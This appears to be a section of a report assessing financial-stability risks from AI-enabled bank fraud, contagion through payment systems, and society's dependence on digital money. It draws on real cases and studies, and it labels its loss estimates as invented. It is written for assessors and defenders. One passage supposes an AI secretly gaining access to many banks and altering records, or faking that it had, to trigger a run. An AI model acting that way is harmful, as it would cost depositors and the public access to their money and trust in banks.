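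C&M Software connected smaller Brazilian institutions to the country's payment system. In June 2025, thieves sent hundreds of Pix payments through C&M from accounts that its clients held at the central bank. São Paulo police traced the break-in to an employee whom the gang had approached, according to LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. BTW Media reports that C&M blames social engineering and the misuse of valid credentials, and that Pix's central settlement engine kept running. The failure was in the controls on who could send instructions through the system.

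Monitoring at one victim, BMP, also seems to have failed. The security company Segura says an executive learned of the theft at four in the morning, when another bank phoned about an unauthorised transfer of R$18 million. bne IntelliNews' *Cyber breach hits Brazil payment firm* (2025) reports that C&M's commercial director said the company's critical systems remained functional. The central bank ordered C&M to cut off the affected institutions' access to its infrastructure.

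The losses are still uncertain. Early reports ranged from R$400 million to R$3 billion, according to LACNIC, and The Paypers later reported a total of R$800 million across at least eight institutions. BMP's own loss was either R$400 million or the R$541 million it reported to the police. By 3 July, BMP had recovered R$160 million, which is 40% of the lower figure or 30% of the higher one.

In February 2025, hackers stole from the crypto exchange Bybit even though several people had to approve the transfer. The hackers had compromised a supplier of wallet software and altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. The approvers all relied on this same display, and they all approved the transfer because it looked like a routine movement of coins. A withdrawal delay on one kind of token did work, giving its issuer time to take back about $43 million.

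Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, lost money without anyone breaking into its systems. In February 2026, its chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign deal. He then got a call from someone who sounded like a lawyer he knew. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026). Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

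E-mails that appeared to come from the law firm then supplied the account details, and the finance director made the transfers on the chairman's word, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which draws on an Italian newspaper investigation. The fraudsters controlled the message, the call and the e-mails, which looked like three independent confirmations. The finance director would probably have exposed the deception by calling the chief executive on a number already on file.

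The controls that worked did so after the money had been transferred. Fideuram's internal checks raised the alarm, a Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and prosecutors traced another €13 million to Portugal. The thieves converted about €36 million into cryptocurrency, and it is still missing. The published figures leave roughly €6 million unexplained, so the 56% recovery rate is approximate.

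In all four cases, someone with genuine authority, or a system holding genuine credentials, gave the order. None shows AI agents emptying many accounts, and in the only one where AI reportedly played a role, it was used to persuade a person.

### An invented loss estimate

For a theft from many customers, the calculation multiplies the share of accounts that get past each stage. Suppose that agents target 1,000,000 accounts and enter 10% of them. Transfers pass the bank's checks at 20% of the accounts entered, and the agents take $5,000 from each of those before the bank stops the pattern. The gross loss is

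*1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × $5,000 = $100 million*

If banks recover 30% of the money, the net loss is $70 million. Refunding customers would shift this loss to the banks without reducing it.

Some of these assumptions can be compared with real results. UK Finance says that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, which implies a pass rate of 30%. Using that rate instead of 20% would make the net loss $105 million. The British figure measures value rather than accounts and includes card fraud, so it is only a rough guide. The assumed 30% recovery rate is within the range of the four large thefts but far above the 9.3% that Pix users got back. With 9.3% recovered and a 20% pass rate, the net loss would be almost $91 million.

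The thieves also need somewhere to send the money. If each mule account can receive and pass on $10,000 before its bank blocks it, $100 million requires 10,000 accounts. That is about four-fifths as many as the mules that UK Finance counted in a whole year. The number doubles if the thieves pass all the money through a second set of accounts to hide its origin. The gross loss is therefore

*the lower of (accounts robbed × amount taken from each) and (mule accounts × amount each can pass on)*

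Thieves with only 2,000 mule accounts could move no more than $20 million, however many customers' logins they had. Better tools for faking identities would raise this limit by making accounts cheaper to open. Opening 10,000 accounts under false names would cost $30 million at $3,000 each, a large part of the proceeds, but only $3 million at $300 each.

Detection time affects both how much the agents take and how much is recovered. The next table assumes that a limit holds the agents to $1,000 per account per hour, and that money becomes harder to recover as it is transferred onward. The recovery rates are invented too.

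| Time until the bank stops the pattern | Taken from each account | Gross loss | Recovered | Net loss | Mule accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1,000 | $20 million | 60% | $8 million | 2,000 |
| 2.5 hours | $2,500 | $50 million | 45% | $27.5 million | 5,000 |
| 5 hours | $5,000 | $100 million | 30% | $70 million | 10,000 |
| 10 hours | $10,000 | $200 million | 10% | $180 million | 20,000 |

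In the five-hour case, halving either the share of accounts entered or the share of transfers that pass the checks would cut the net loss to $35 million. Doubling the recovery rate would cut it to $40 million. Halving the detection time would cut it to $27.5 million, so on these assumptions detection time matters most.

That result depends on the hourly limit. Without one, agents could send the full $5,000 from every account in the first minute. A bank that noticed within an hour might still recover 60%, but the net loss would be $40 million instead of $8 million. Detection can reduce the amount taken only if something slows the theft. A bank that has invested heavily in monitoring but allows large instant payments to new recipients has therefore probably spent its money on the wrong safeguard.

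The 20% pass rate could mean that the checks miss one account in five, or that there is a one-in-five chance that the agents find a method that works on every account they enter. In the second case, there is an 80% chance that the gross loss is zero and a 20% chance that it is $500 million. The average loss is $100 million in both cases, but the bank needs much more money in reserve in the second. Agents that share what they learn make the second case more likely, so an assessor should report the worst case as well as the average.

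### What changes when the thief uses cryptocurrency

Several of these limits don't apply to cryptocurrency, because no bank handles the transfer. A thief who controls the keys to a crypto wallet faces no daily limit unless the owner built one into the wallet, and the network does not check names or process recalls. The thief also doesn't need mule accounts to receive the coins, since anyone can create new addresses at almost no cost. In the invented estimate, the thief would therefore not need the 10,000 accounts until converting the coins to ordinary money.

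Exchanges can still freeze the coins they hold for customers, and Marino and Juels note that some stablecoin issuers can both freeze and confiscate tokens. Exchanges and issuers also need to act quickly, because a thief can swap a stablecoin for bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. The thieves in the Bybit case converted most of their ether into bitcoin within weeks.

Crypto owners can limit access to their savings by keeping them in "cold" wallets, which stay offline. Laura Spiekerman, a co-founder of the fraud-prevention company Alloy, told Axios that holders of ordinary money could copy this practice. The idea has merit, but Bybit's stolen coins came from a cold wallet. Keeping the keys offline did not help once staff had approved a transaction whose true details they could not see.

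Bank thefts can also turn into crypto thefts, as at Fideuram. An assessor should therefore find out how quickly a customer's money can reach a crypto exchange, and whether the bank applies a lower limit or a longer delay to those payments.

### When the bank's own payment system is compromised

The estimate for customer accounts does not apply if an intruder can send payments as the bank itself. Customers' balances and daily limits no longer restrict the theft, and no customer sees a strange payment on her statement. The loss falls first on the bank, and the most that the intruder can take is

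*the lower of (money and credit available for settlement) and (payments sent before someone blocks them × maximum size of each)*

Ten payments at FedNow's $10 million maximum would equal the $100 million gross loss from the 20,000 robbed customers, and would take ten minutes at one payment a minute. If the bank took an hour to react, the loss could reach $600 million, provided that the bank had the funds and the receiving banks accepted the payments. The intruder would also need far fewer receiving accounts if nobody questioned the large sums, as the Bangladesh Bank case shows.

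In response to this danger, Brazil's central bank set a limit in its settlement system, which since September 2025 has automatically rejected any Pix payment above R$15,000 from an institution that connects through an outside technology provider. The R$18 million transfer that alerted BMP would now take 1,200 payments, and stealing R$800 million would take more than 53,000, which makes such a burst easier to notice. In December 2025, the central bank also gave direct participants automatic warnings of unusual movements in their settlement accounts and a way to block those accounts themselves.

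Banco Central do Brasil says that no attack on its own systems has succeeded, and that attackers get in through participating institutions. The new rules have not ended such attacks. The Paypers reports that BTG Pactual, a large investment bank, suspended Pix after an $18 million theft, and that Banco do Nordeste did the same in January 2026 after an attack on one of its suppliers. The BTG loss was much smaller than the C&M loss, but one case is not enough to tell whether the new controls were the reason.

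For thefts from a bank's own accounts, an assessor should ask who can block the settlement account at four in the morning, how long that takes, and whether the alert comes from a system the intruder could not have altered.

### What the official fraud totals measure

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over 1 million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the losses and account takeover for $360 million, from about 4,700 complaints. An FBI warning in November 2025 had reported more account takeover complaints but smaller losses, so the bureau may have reclassified some cases since. Either way, criminals persuaded victims to send most of the reported money, and stronger logins would not have stopped those payments.

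Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half the total. Of this, $7.2 billion came from crypto investment scams, in which victims typically sent the money themselves, so the $11.4 billion should not be read as the amount hackers stole from wallets.

The FBI also reported AI-related losses for the first time. They came to $893 million from 22,364 complaints, or 4.3% of all losses. PPC Land describes these as complaints "referencing AI", so the figure depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. Someone who received a well-written message may not know that AI wrote it. The FBI acknowledges that the true number could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

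The count could also be too high for investment scams, which made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Some victims may have mentioned AI only because the fraudster advertised an AI trading system. Even an accurate count would not show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI. Nor would it measure the risk from agents with access to accounts, since it would group losses from cloned voices with losses from agents that make payments.

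British fraud losses rose 4% to £1.28 billion in 2025, across a record 4.06 million cases. Payment Expert (2026) reports that unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the customer makes the payment, fell 5% to £703.4 million. Losses from customers tricked into sending money rose 19% to £576.4 million, and banks reimbursed £354.3 million of that, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. UK Finance's totals include money that banks later recovered, so they should be compared with the $100 million in the invented estimate, not the $70 million.

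That $100 million would be less than 0.5% of all losses reported to the FBI in a year, but more than a quarter of those from account takeover. Banks as a group already absorb larger fraud losses. A single bank would be in a much more difficult position if it lost that amount in five hours and 100,000 of its customers discovered that someone had been in their accounts.

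## Estimating how losses would spread through the banking system

A theft of $100 million from a bank with $100 billion of deposits would equal 0.1% of its deposits. The IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024) puts extreme losses from a cyber incident at $2.5 billion, more than four times the 2017 level, which would still be only 2.5% of this bank's deposits. A healthy bank of that size would probably survive either loss. A wider crisis would start only if others reacted, for example if customers withdrew their money or other banks held back payments.

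### Four ways for trouble to spread

Banks use the money they receive during the day to make their own payments. In a hypothetical example, Bank B starts the day with $40 billion in reserves, sends $28 billion to Bank A and receives $30 billion from it, so it ends the day with $42 billion. If a cyberattack stops Bank A from sending payments but not from receiving them, Bank B ends the day with $12 billion. Bank B may then struggle to pay Bank C, even though it was not attacked itself.

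Depositors may also withdraw their money en masse because of a cyber incident or the fear of one. Such a cyber run can hit banks that no one has attacked. Duffie and Younger (2019) explain in *Cyber Runs* that news of an attack on one bank gives large depositors at another a reason to withdraw, in case their own bank is next. Those who expect others to withdraw have a further reason to hurry. Duffie and Younger cite a June 2014 run on the Bulgarian bank FIB, which followed deceptive e-mails claiming that the bank was short of cash. Depositors were already nervous because another bank had got into trouble.

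A third danger is that nobody trusts a bank's ledger. If an intruder may have altered the balances, the bank cannot safely let customers withdraw money, and other banks cannot tell whether it is solvent. The bank may have to stop all payments while it checks its records, leaving other banks short of cash.

Finally, a shared supplier can fail and cause any of these problems at many banks on the same day, which leaves fewer healthy banks to lend to those in trouble.

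### When a large bank cannot send payments

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made the most detailed estimate of the payments problem in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*. They took records of Fedwire payments from 2018 and, for each day, removed the payments sent by one of the five most active banks, which together send almost half of all Fedwire payments by value. In the simulation, that bank still received payments, because Fedwire can credit a bank's account even if the bank's own computers are down. They then recalculated every other bank's reserves at the end of the day, and counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell far enough below their usual level.

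On average, only 6% of institutions were impaired, but they included some of the largest and held about 38% of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. The journal version of *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) gives a lower figure of 31%. A bank with unusually low reserves may still be able to borrow, so neither figure is a forecast of bank failures.

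The main simulation assumes that the other banks keep making payments as normal. If they hoard cash instead, the share of impaired banks rises by only about 1%, but many more payments go unsent. The value of those payments could exceed 2.5 times the daily GDP of the United States, which was then roughly $56 billion. In this extreme case, the unsent payments would have been about 5% of the roughly $2.8 trillion that Fedwire carried each day, although the people waiting for them could still have suffered badly.

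The simulation also assumes that the attack lasts one day. If the attack continues, the average shortfall across the system grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by day five, about 20% of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time.

The assumption that only one bank is attacked would not hold if an AI acted on many banks at once. Eisenbach and colleagues partly cover this case by simulating what happens when every client of a shared service provider stops sending payments. When the provider had several large and medium-sized clients, banks holding an average of 60% of the sector's assets became impaired.

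They also found that on 9% of days, a group of domestic banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could impair at least one of the largest institutions by failing to pay. Raising the size limit to $50 billion increased this to 40% of days. An attacker with cheap AI could therefore do systemic damage by attacking weakly defended small banks instead of the largest ones. But the economists found these groups by searching confidential payment records, which an attacker would probably not have.

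### What happened when a real provider went offline

Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, studied a real multi-day attack on a large technology company that provided core services to American banks. The paper does not name the company or give the date. After discovering the attack, the company took its systems offline, and some client banks could no longer send Fedwire payments in their usual way.

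Kotidis and Schreft compared the change in these banks' payments with the change at banks that did not depend on the company. On the first day, which was the worst, the client banks sent an estimated 33% fewer payments, and 46% less by value, than they would have without the attack. But the attack disrupted only 0.32% of all Fedwire payments that day.

The overall effect was small partly because the biggest banks usually send their payments directly to Fedwire, and partly because the client banks switched to slower, more manual methods. Without those methods, the attack would have disrupted 0.7% of all Fedwire payments. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, which let the client banks send 6% more by value on the first day. They used the extra time for larger payments.

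The shortage still spread to banks that had no connection with the company. Kotidis and Schreft measured each bank's exposure by the share of its incoming payments that normally came from the company's clients. Each 1% increase in exposure went with a 0.7% fall in payments from those clients on the first day. Smaller banks with little cash tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the largest drew on their own reserves. The exposed banks also sent more payments in the evening, which mostly kept them from passing the shortage on.

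The 0.32% in this study and the 60% in the New York Fed simulation measure different things. Kotidis and Schreft counted payments that failed to go out, whereas the simulation added up the assets of banks left with low reserves. The simulation also assumed that the provider's clients had no other way to pay. Such alternatives mattered in the real attack. Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in the journal version of *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, conclude that the continuity plans of the banks and the provider cut the effect by more than half.

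The same result can't be relied on if AI agents attack several providers together. In the real case, manual methods worked, staff could prove who they were, and healthy banks had cash to lend. An attack on many institutions could remove all of these advantages.

Staff can also send only so many payments by hand. Suppose a bank normally sends 2,000 payments a day. If ten employees each need ten minutes per payment, they can send 480 in an eight-hour day. They may cover most of the value by sending the largest payments first, but people expecting small payments could wait for days. An assessor can get real figures by asking a bank to run the exercise.

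### Whether large banks could survive a run

Duffie and Younger used figures from the third quarter of 2018 to examine whether 12 large American financial institutions had enough cash and saleable assets to survive a cyber run. They looked at wholesale deposits, which belong to companies and other institutions, because these depositors tend to move money faster than households. The 12 held more than $2.8 trillion of such deposits, and their cash and saleable assets equalled 78% of that amount. Coverage varied widely, and the banks that specialise in holding securities for investors could cover only about half of their wholesale deposits.

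The study tested a typical large bank against three runs, each lasting 30 days.

| Run | Share of wholesale deposits withdrawn | Result for a typical large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly what liquidity rules anticipate | 24% | Enough liquid assets |
| Adverse cyber run | 50% | Enough liquid assets |
| Severe cyber run | 75% | Moderate shortfalls |

In the severe case, the bank could cover the shortfalls by borrowing against its securities from investors or the Federal Reserve. Duffie and Younger call their assumptions crude, and Younger worked for JPMorgan, one of the banks in the sample. The result is still plausible for the largest banks but should not be applied to a regional bank with fewer liquid assets.

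The study is less reassuring about payments. Even a bank with plenty of cash could stop receiving money if companies feared their funds would get stuck there. Companies might move their cash into money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, but these funds aren't built to process payrolls and have no direct access to the Federal Reserve. Duffie and Younger therefore propose an "emergency payment node", a simple standby bank that would handle essential payments between major financial firms.

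An AI acting on many banks would break two of the study's assumptions. One is that selling bonds doesn't push down their price. Buyers may pay nearly full value when one bank sells $15 billion of bonds, but if twenty banks sell at once and the price falls by 5%, a bank selling that amount loses $750 million. The loss weakens the bank, which can frighten more depositors.

Banks can avoid this loss by borrowing against the bonds, but only while lenders are willing. They do much of this borrowing in the repo market, where they exchange securities for cash and agree to reverse the trade soon afterwards. Repo rates can rise sharply even without a cyberattack. The Office of Financial Research paper *Short Circuiting Short Term Funding* (2026) notes that they jumped from about 2% to nearly 10% on 17 September 2019 because of a perceived cash shortage.

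The other assumption, that household deposits mostly stay where they are, has been reasonable so far. The IMF's April 2024 chapter on cyber risk found that no significant cyber run had yet occurred, and that smaller American banks had only modest, somewhat persistent deposit outflows after attacks. But those attacks generally came one at a time. According to the ESRB, financial stability relies on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Past outflows are therefore a good guide to how depositors would respond to an isolated attack on a small bank, but not to how they would respond if fifty banks reported intrusions in the same week.

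### An invented run and Silicon Valley Bank

Suppose that a bank has $100 billion of deposits and $20 billion of liquid assets, and that customers withdraw 15% of the remaining deposits each day. The total withdrawn is

*starting deposits × [1 − (1 − daily withdrawal rate)^days]*

The bank pays out $15 billion on the first day and $12.75 billion on the second, or $27.75 billion in total. If withdrawals arrive at a steady pace, it runs out of liquid assets about two-fifths of the way through day two. By then it has paid out 200 times the $100 million stolen.

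| Daily withdrawal rate | Withdrawn on day one | Total by end of day two | Liquid assets run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $1.99 billion | Day 23 |
| 5% | $5 billion | $9.75 billion | Day 5 |
| 15% | $15 billion | $27.75 billion | Day 2 |
| 25% | $25 billion | $43.75 billion | Day 1 |

At 1% a day, managers have three weeks to borrow money, sell assets or find a buyer, but at 25% they must act the same day. The time available matters more than the exact amount of liquid assets. In the 15% case, doubling those assets to $40 billion would only postpone the failure until day four.

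Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), an American lender to technology companies, suffered a run even faster than the one in the example. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its $166 billion in deposits, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026). Managers expected another $100 billion of withdrawals the next day, about 80% of the remaining deposits, but regulators closed the bank that morning. Real runs can therefore accelerate, unlike the constant-rate run in the example.

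The run on Silicon Valley Bank began after it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital, which made customers doubt its solvency. No cyberattack or AI caused the run. The bank's depositors were also unusually likely to leave because many were connected through the same investors and 93.8% of deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022.

Rodríguez Fernández uses the run on Silicon Valley Bank to construct a scenario in which AI makes a bank run worse. Fake videos of panicking executives appear overnight, along with thousands of automated posts, and a regional bank with about 60% of its deposits uninsured loses 25% to 40% of its total deposits in 12 hours.

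That range looks high as a central estimate. If SVB's first-day withdrawals all came from uninsured customers, about 27% of uninsured money left that day. The same rate at a bank with 60% uninsured deposits gives an outflow of

*0.27 × 0.60 = 16% of deposits*

This is close to the 15% in the invented example. Reaching 40% would require two-thirds of the uninsured money to leave in half a day, or insured customers to join the run. AI-generated rumours might cause this, but the SVB figures do not show that they would. An assessor could use 15% as a severe case and 40% as an extreme one.

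### Withdrawals without a theft

Customers' AI agents could also drain deposits from banks while doing what the customers want. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move money from checking accounts paying about 0.1% interest to alternatives paying between 3.3% and 5%, according to the National Law Review. Many people leave money in low-interest accounts because moving it is a nuisance, but an agent could check rates every day and do the paperwork for them.

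The $47 billion estimate of the yearly cost to banks has no named author, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of its scale. If banks lose the difference between the old and new interest rates, the deposits involved would be

*$47 billion ÷ 0.049 = $0.96 trillion, or $47 billion ÷ 0.032 = $1.47 trillion*

The estimate therefore implies that agents would move roughly $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in deposits, or force banks to pay more to keep them. Depositors would earn most of what the banks lost.

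Such a loss of cheap funding is different from a run. Suppose the bank in the example has $30 billion in accounts paying 0.1% and has to raise the rate to 3.3% to stop agents from moving the money. Its costs rise by $960 million a year, which could wipe out much of its profit, but it can still pay every customer who wants to withdraw. It has time to cut costs, charge more for loans or raise other funding. In a run, even a profitable bank can fail because it cannot find enough cash within hours.

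A slow loss of deposits can turn into a run. SVB's deposits had been shrinking for months before March 2023, and partly in response it sold bonds, which frightened its customers. Agents could make the change more abrupt if many of them follow the same rule, such as leaving any bank whose share price falls by 10% in a day. If one company's agents managed 20% of the invented bank's deposits and all moved the money in the same hour, they would use up its $20 billion of liquid assets without any agent making a mistake or any customer intending a run.

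Current liquidity rules were not designed for AI agents moving deposits at scale. American rules assume that only 3% of stable household deposits leave during 30 days of stress, which would be $1.8 billion if the hypothetical bank has $60 billion of such deposits. If agents moved 15% of them, the outflow would be $9 billion.

For now, the danger is small at banks that stop outside agents from moving money. An assessor should track what share of deposits agents are allowed to move, and how much of that share depends on a single provider. Transfer limits, which slow theft, would also slow an outflow of deposits.

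Evidence that AI systems would all react together comes mainly from securities markets. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) lists synchronised trading strategies among the risks that authorities need to see more clearly. Rodríguez Fernández cites an IMF finding that AI-powered investment funds traded more than other funds, and that their trading spiked in the market turmoil of March 2020. How investors react to prices is only a rough guide to how AI agents would move household savings, though the same events could prompt both to act. Investors' agents might then sell bonds just when banks need to sell theirs to pay depositors.

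Agents could also make runs less likely. An agent managing $1 million for a customer could divide it among several banks so that insurance covers all of it. The customer would then have less reason to rush to withdraw it from any of them. Whether agents slow or speed up a run will depend on what their developers tell them to do when a bank is in trouble.

### Central bank loans, payment stops and deposit insurance

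A central bank can lend reserves to a bank that has run short. In 1985, a software failure left the Bank of New York unable to deliver securities as promised. The Federal Reserve lent it $23 billion, which kept the failure from causing shortages at other banks.

The borrower has to provide collateral, and the central bank protects itself by valuing it at less than its full price. If the invented bank pledges $40 billion of customer loans and can borrow 70% of their value, it gets another $28 billion. With $48 billion in total, it can pay withdrawals at 15% a day until the end of day four. That might be long enough to reach a weekend and find a buyer.

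But the bank has to prepare the collateral in advance. SVB had not pledged enough to the Federal Reserve and could not move more there in time. After a cyberattack, a bank with damaged records may also be unable to prove that it owns the loans it wants to pledge. Lending cannot restart a bank's payment software, but it can help the banks that are waiting to be paid, as it did in the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied.

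Authorities can also suspend payments or close banks for a few days. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that an attack on a bank's data or systems might require a bank holiday to allow time for recovery. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week, and much of the withdrawn money returned when sound banks reopened. A suspension immediately prevents thieves and frightened depositors from moving money, but it also stops wage and rent payments. If people expect one, they may rush to withdraw before it starts. A bank holiday is most useful if the authorities can use the time to find out which banks are safe, and can convince the public of their findings when the banks reopen.

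Deposit insurance removes much of the reason for depositors to withdraw money in a panic, but only for insured deposits. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account ownership in the United States, €100,000 in the European Union and, since December 2025, £120,000 in Britain. Most households are below these limits, but many companies are not. A firm that pays 500 employees $4,000 each needs $2 million on payday, eight times the American limit.

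Insurance also doesn't help customers who are locked out of a bank that has not failed. Duffie and Younger argue that big depositors care about continual access as well as safety, because they need the money for daily payments. A company might therefore withdraw its money from a solvent bank that had been attacked, even if insurance covered every dollar.

Governments sometimes protect deposits above the insurance limit. On 12 March 2023, American authorities promised to protect all of SVB's depositors, and the Federal Reserve offered banks a new type of loan against their bonds. These measures helped contain the panic, but an assessor should not assume that a government would do the same for every bank after a cyberattack. The American insurance fund holds less than 2% of the deposits it insures. It can borrow from the Treasury, but it was designed on the assumption that most banks will not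 fail together.

### When one bank's loss becomes everyone's

The importance of the attacked firm affects how far its problems spread. Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, built an index of this danger for about 5,000 American financial firms and their suppliers. In simplified form, it is

*level of attacker activity × sum over all firms of (vulnerability of the firm × its importance to the system)*

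With invented scores, a small bank with a vulnerability of 5 and an importance of 1 adds 5 to the sum, while a very large bank with a vulnerability of 1 and an importance of 50 adds 50. In the real data, a few of the largest firms account for most of the danger from financial institutions. Among suppliers, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple are leading contributors.

The model assumes that attackers know less about a firm's importance to the financial system than about its weaknesses. That may be true of a criminal looking for money, but a state that wants disruption could use AI to study how firms depend on one another. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate how much such knowledge would increase the damage. An attack on one of the worst days of the year for the whole system does about 11% more damage than one on a typical day. An attacker who chooses the worst date for a particular large bank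 does 38% more damage than one who knows nothing.

The damage from an attack also depends on the state of the markets. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) found that an attack on one of the five largest banks in February and March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, would have had about 50% more impact than in the rest of that year. The estimated impact fell in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve put large amounts of cash into the markets. An assessor should therefore test each scenario in a month of market stress as well as a normal one.

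A shortage of cash can also become a real loss if payments that an attacked bank failed to send turn into legal disputes or failed trades, because the banks expecting the money may never receive all of it. In the 2018 simulations, the shortfall at a badly affected bank (at the 95th percentile) could reach 37% of its core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses and that an overnight loan cannot replace.

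Fear spreads furthest when nobody knows which banks are safe. Suppose that an AI has altered records at three banks out of 100, but no one can say which three. A company that keeps $10 million at one of them faces only a 3% chance that its bank is affected. If moving the money costs $1,000 and being locked out would cost $100,000, the expected loss from staying is

*0.03 × $100,000 = $3,000*

The company should therefore move its money, and so should similar companies at the other 97 banks. If the authorities can show that the company's bank is safe, the company has no reason to leave. An AI that gained secret access to many banks could cause such a run without altering any records, if it could make people believe it had altered them.

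The central bank can create as many reserves as the system needs, so a general shortage of cash need not last. A cyberattack would cause a system-wide crisis only if that cash could not reach the banks that need it, or if the banks' losses were too large for loans to solve. The cash may not reach them because payment systems are down, because banks cannot prove what collateral they own, or because the run is over before anyone can approve the loan. An assessor should ask how long it takes to verify collateral, approve a loan and send the money when twenty banks apply at once, and compare that with the day and a half that the invented bank had.

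## Judging society's dependence on digital money and its capacity to recover

A central bank can lend a bank all the reserves it needs, but the bank's customers still can't buy groceries if their cards don't work. How badly an attack hurts them depends on how long the outage lasts, what other ways they have to pay, and how soon the bank can produce records that everyone trusts.

### What stops after an hour, a day and a week

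In *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues at the Bank of England list three vital services that an outage can interrupt: payments and settlement, the channelling of savings into investment, and insurance. Most people can wait a week for a loan or an insurance payout, but many can't wait that long for their wages.

The next table shows roughly what to expect if accounts, electronic payments and digital logins failed nationwide. It assumes that power and phone networks still work and that nobody has organised a fallback.

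| | An hour | A day | A week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | Queues; customers with cash carry on | Many card-only shops close | Shops can't pay suppliers, and deliveries slow |
| Wages | No effect on most days | Workers due their pay that day may miss rent | Most weekly-paid workers have missed a payday |
| Benefits | Little effect | That day's claimants go without | Claimants without savings need emergency help |
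| Fuel | Unattended pumps stop | Drivers without cash cut their journeys | Hauliers run short, which affects other supplies |
| Medicines | Delays at the till | Some pharmacies can't check prescriptions or insurance | Some patients run out of regular medicines |
| Public services | Online forms wait | Offices postpone appointments | People miss legal deadlines, and queues build up |

### Evidence from real outages

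AI caused none of the following outages, but the effect on a household is much the same whatever the cause.

A partial failure lasting a few hours is mostly a nuisance. On 1 June 2018, a component in one of Visa's European data centres partly failed, and its backup did not take over properly. Visa told British members of parliament that 5.2 million of the 51.2 million payments attempted over about ten hours had failed. Many customers could try again or use another company's card.

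The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was much more disruptive. The power failed at 12:33 and was back almost everywhere by the next morning. CaixaBank's researchers estimated that card spending in Spanish shops fell by about 40% that day and online spending by more than half. These figures include the hours before the blackout. If 40% of a normal day's shop spending takes place before 12:33, shop spending after that time fell by about two-thirds. Some of the fall happened because shops also lost their lights and refrigerators, so it is not a good estimate of the effect of a payment failure alone.

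Wages and benefits depend on settlement systems that most people have never heard of. On 27 February 2025, a hardware fault stopped T2, the euro area's system for large payments, for most of the working day. Some people in Greece and Austria got their wages, pensions or benefits late.

The Royal Bank of Scotland group had a much longer failure in June 2012, after a software update went wrong. Every other bank in the country was working, but the failure still affected more than 6.5 million customers over several weeks, according to Britain's FCA. Some could not make mortgage payments on time or get cash abroad, and some companies could not pay their staff.

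A failure outside the banks can stop people from buying fuel and medicine. In October 2021, a cyberattack disabled the cards that Iranians use to buy subsidised petrol and disrupted about 4,300 filling stations. In February 2024, ransomware struck Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for American pharmacies. Some pharmacies could not confirm patients' insurance coverage, so patients had to pay the full price or wait.

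The best recent evidence on digital identity comes from South Korea. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon took 647 public systems offline, including mobile identity cards and the post office's banking service. The government told people to bring physical identity documents to public offices. It restored post office banking within days, but a week after the fire fewer than one in five of the 647 systems were working. The government could restore only the most urgent services quickly, even though it had no intruder to remove.

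### Sweden and countries that use more cash

People in Sweden use cash for about one in ten purchases in shops, according to the Riksbank's surveys. The European Central Bank found that cash accounted for 52% of such payments in the euro area in 2024, and just over 60% in Austria. If all cards stopped working and people made only their usual cash purchases, shops would keep about six in ten sales in Austria but only one in ten in Sweden. They would lose an even larger share of their revenue, because people tend to use cash for small purchases. In the euro area, cash made up only 39% of payments by value.

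The stock of cash differs even more. Sweden had roughly SEK 60 billion in notes and coins in 2024, or about €500 per person. The euro area had about €1.6 trillion, or €4,500 per person, though people abroad hold a large part of it. A country with little cash also has fewer cash machines and fewer staff used to handling notes. It can't quickly return to cash in an emergency, because shops need change and vans to deliver it.

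People with no savings whose wages or benefits were due that day would suffer first. An FCA survey in 2024 found that 10% of British adults had no savings and another 21% had less than £1,000. Small shops would suffer soon after, because they may need each day's takings to buy stock for the next. Older people who still use cash may cope better than their neighbours for a few days, but only if the nearest shop accepts it, and many shops in Sweden do not.

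### How much the fallbacks can carry

The capacities in the table are partly official recommendations and partly invented examples, marked as such.

| Fallback | Capacity | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at home | €70 to €100 per person covers essentials for about three days, according to several European authorities | Shops that accept cash and have change |
| Cash machines | Invented: €100,000 in a machine serves 1,000 people taking €100 each | Power, a data link, a working bank ledger and deliveries of notes |
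| Offline card payments | Sweden's plan covers food, medicine and fuel for up to seven days | Power or batteries, suitable cards and terminals, and later settlement |
| Another payment system | Invented: if cards carry 10 million payments a day and the other system can take 2 million more, it replaces one in five | Spare capacity, phones or terminals, and accounts at working banks |
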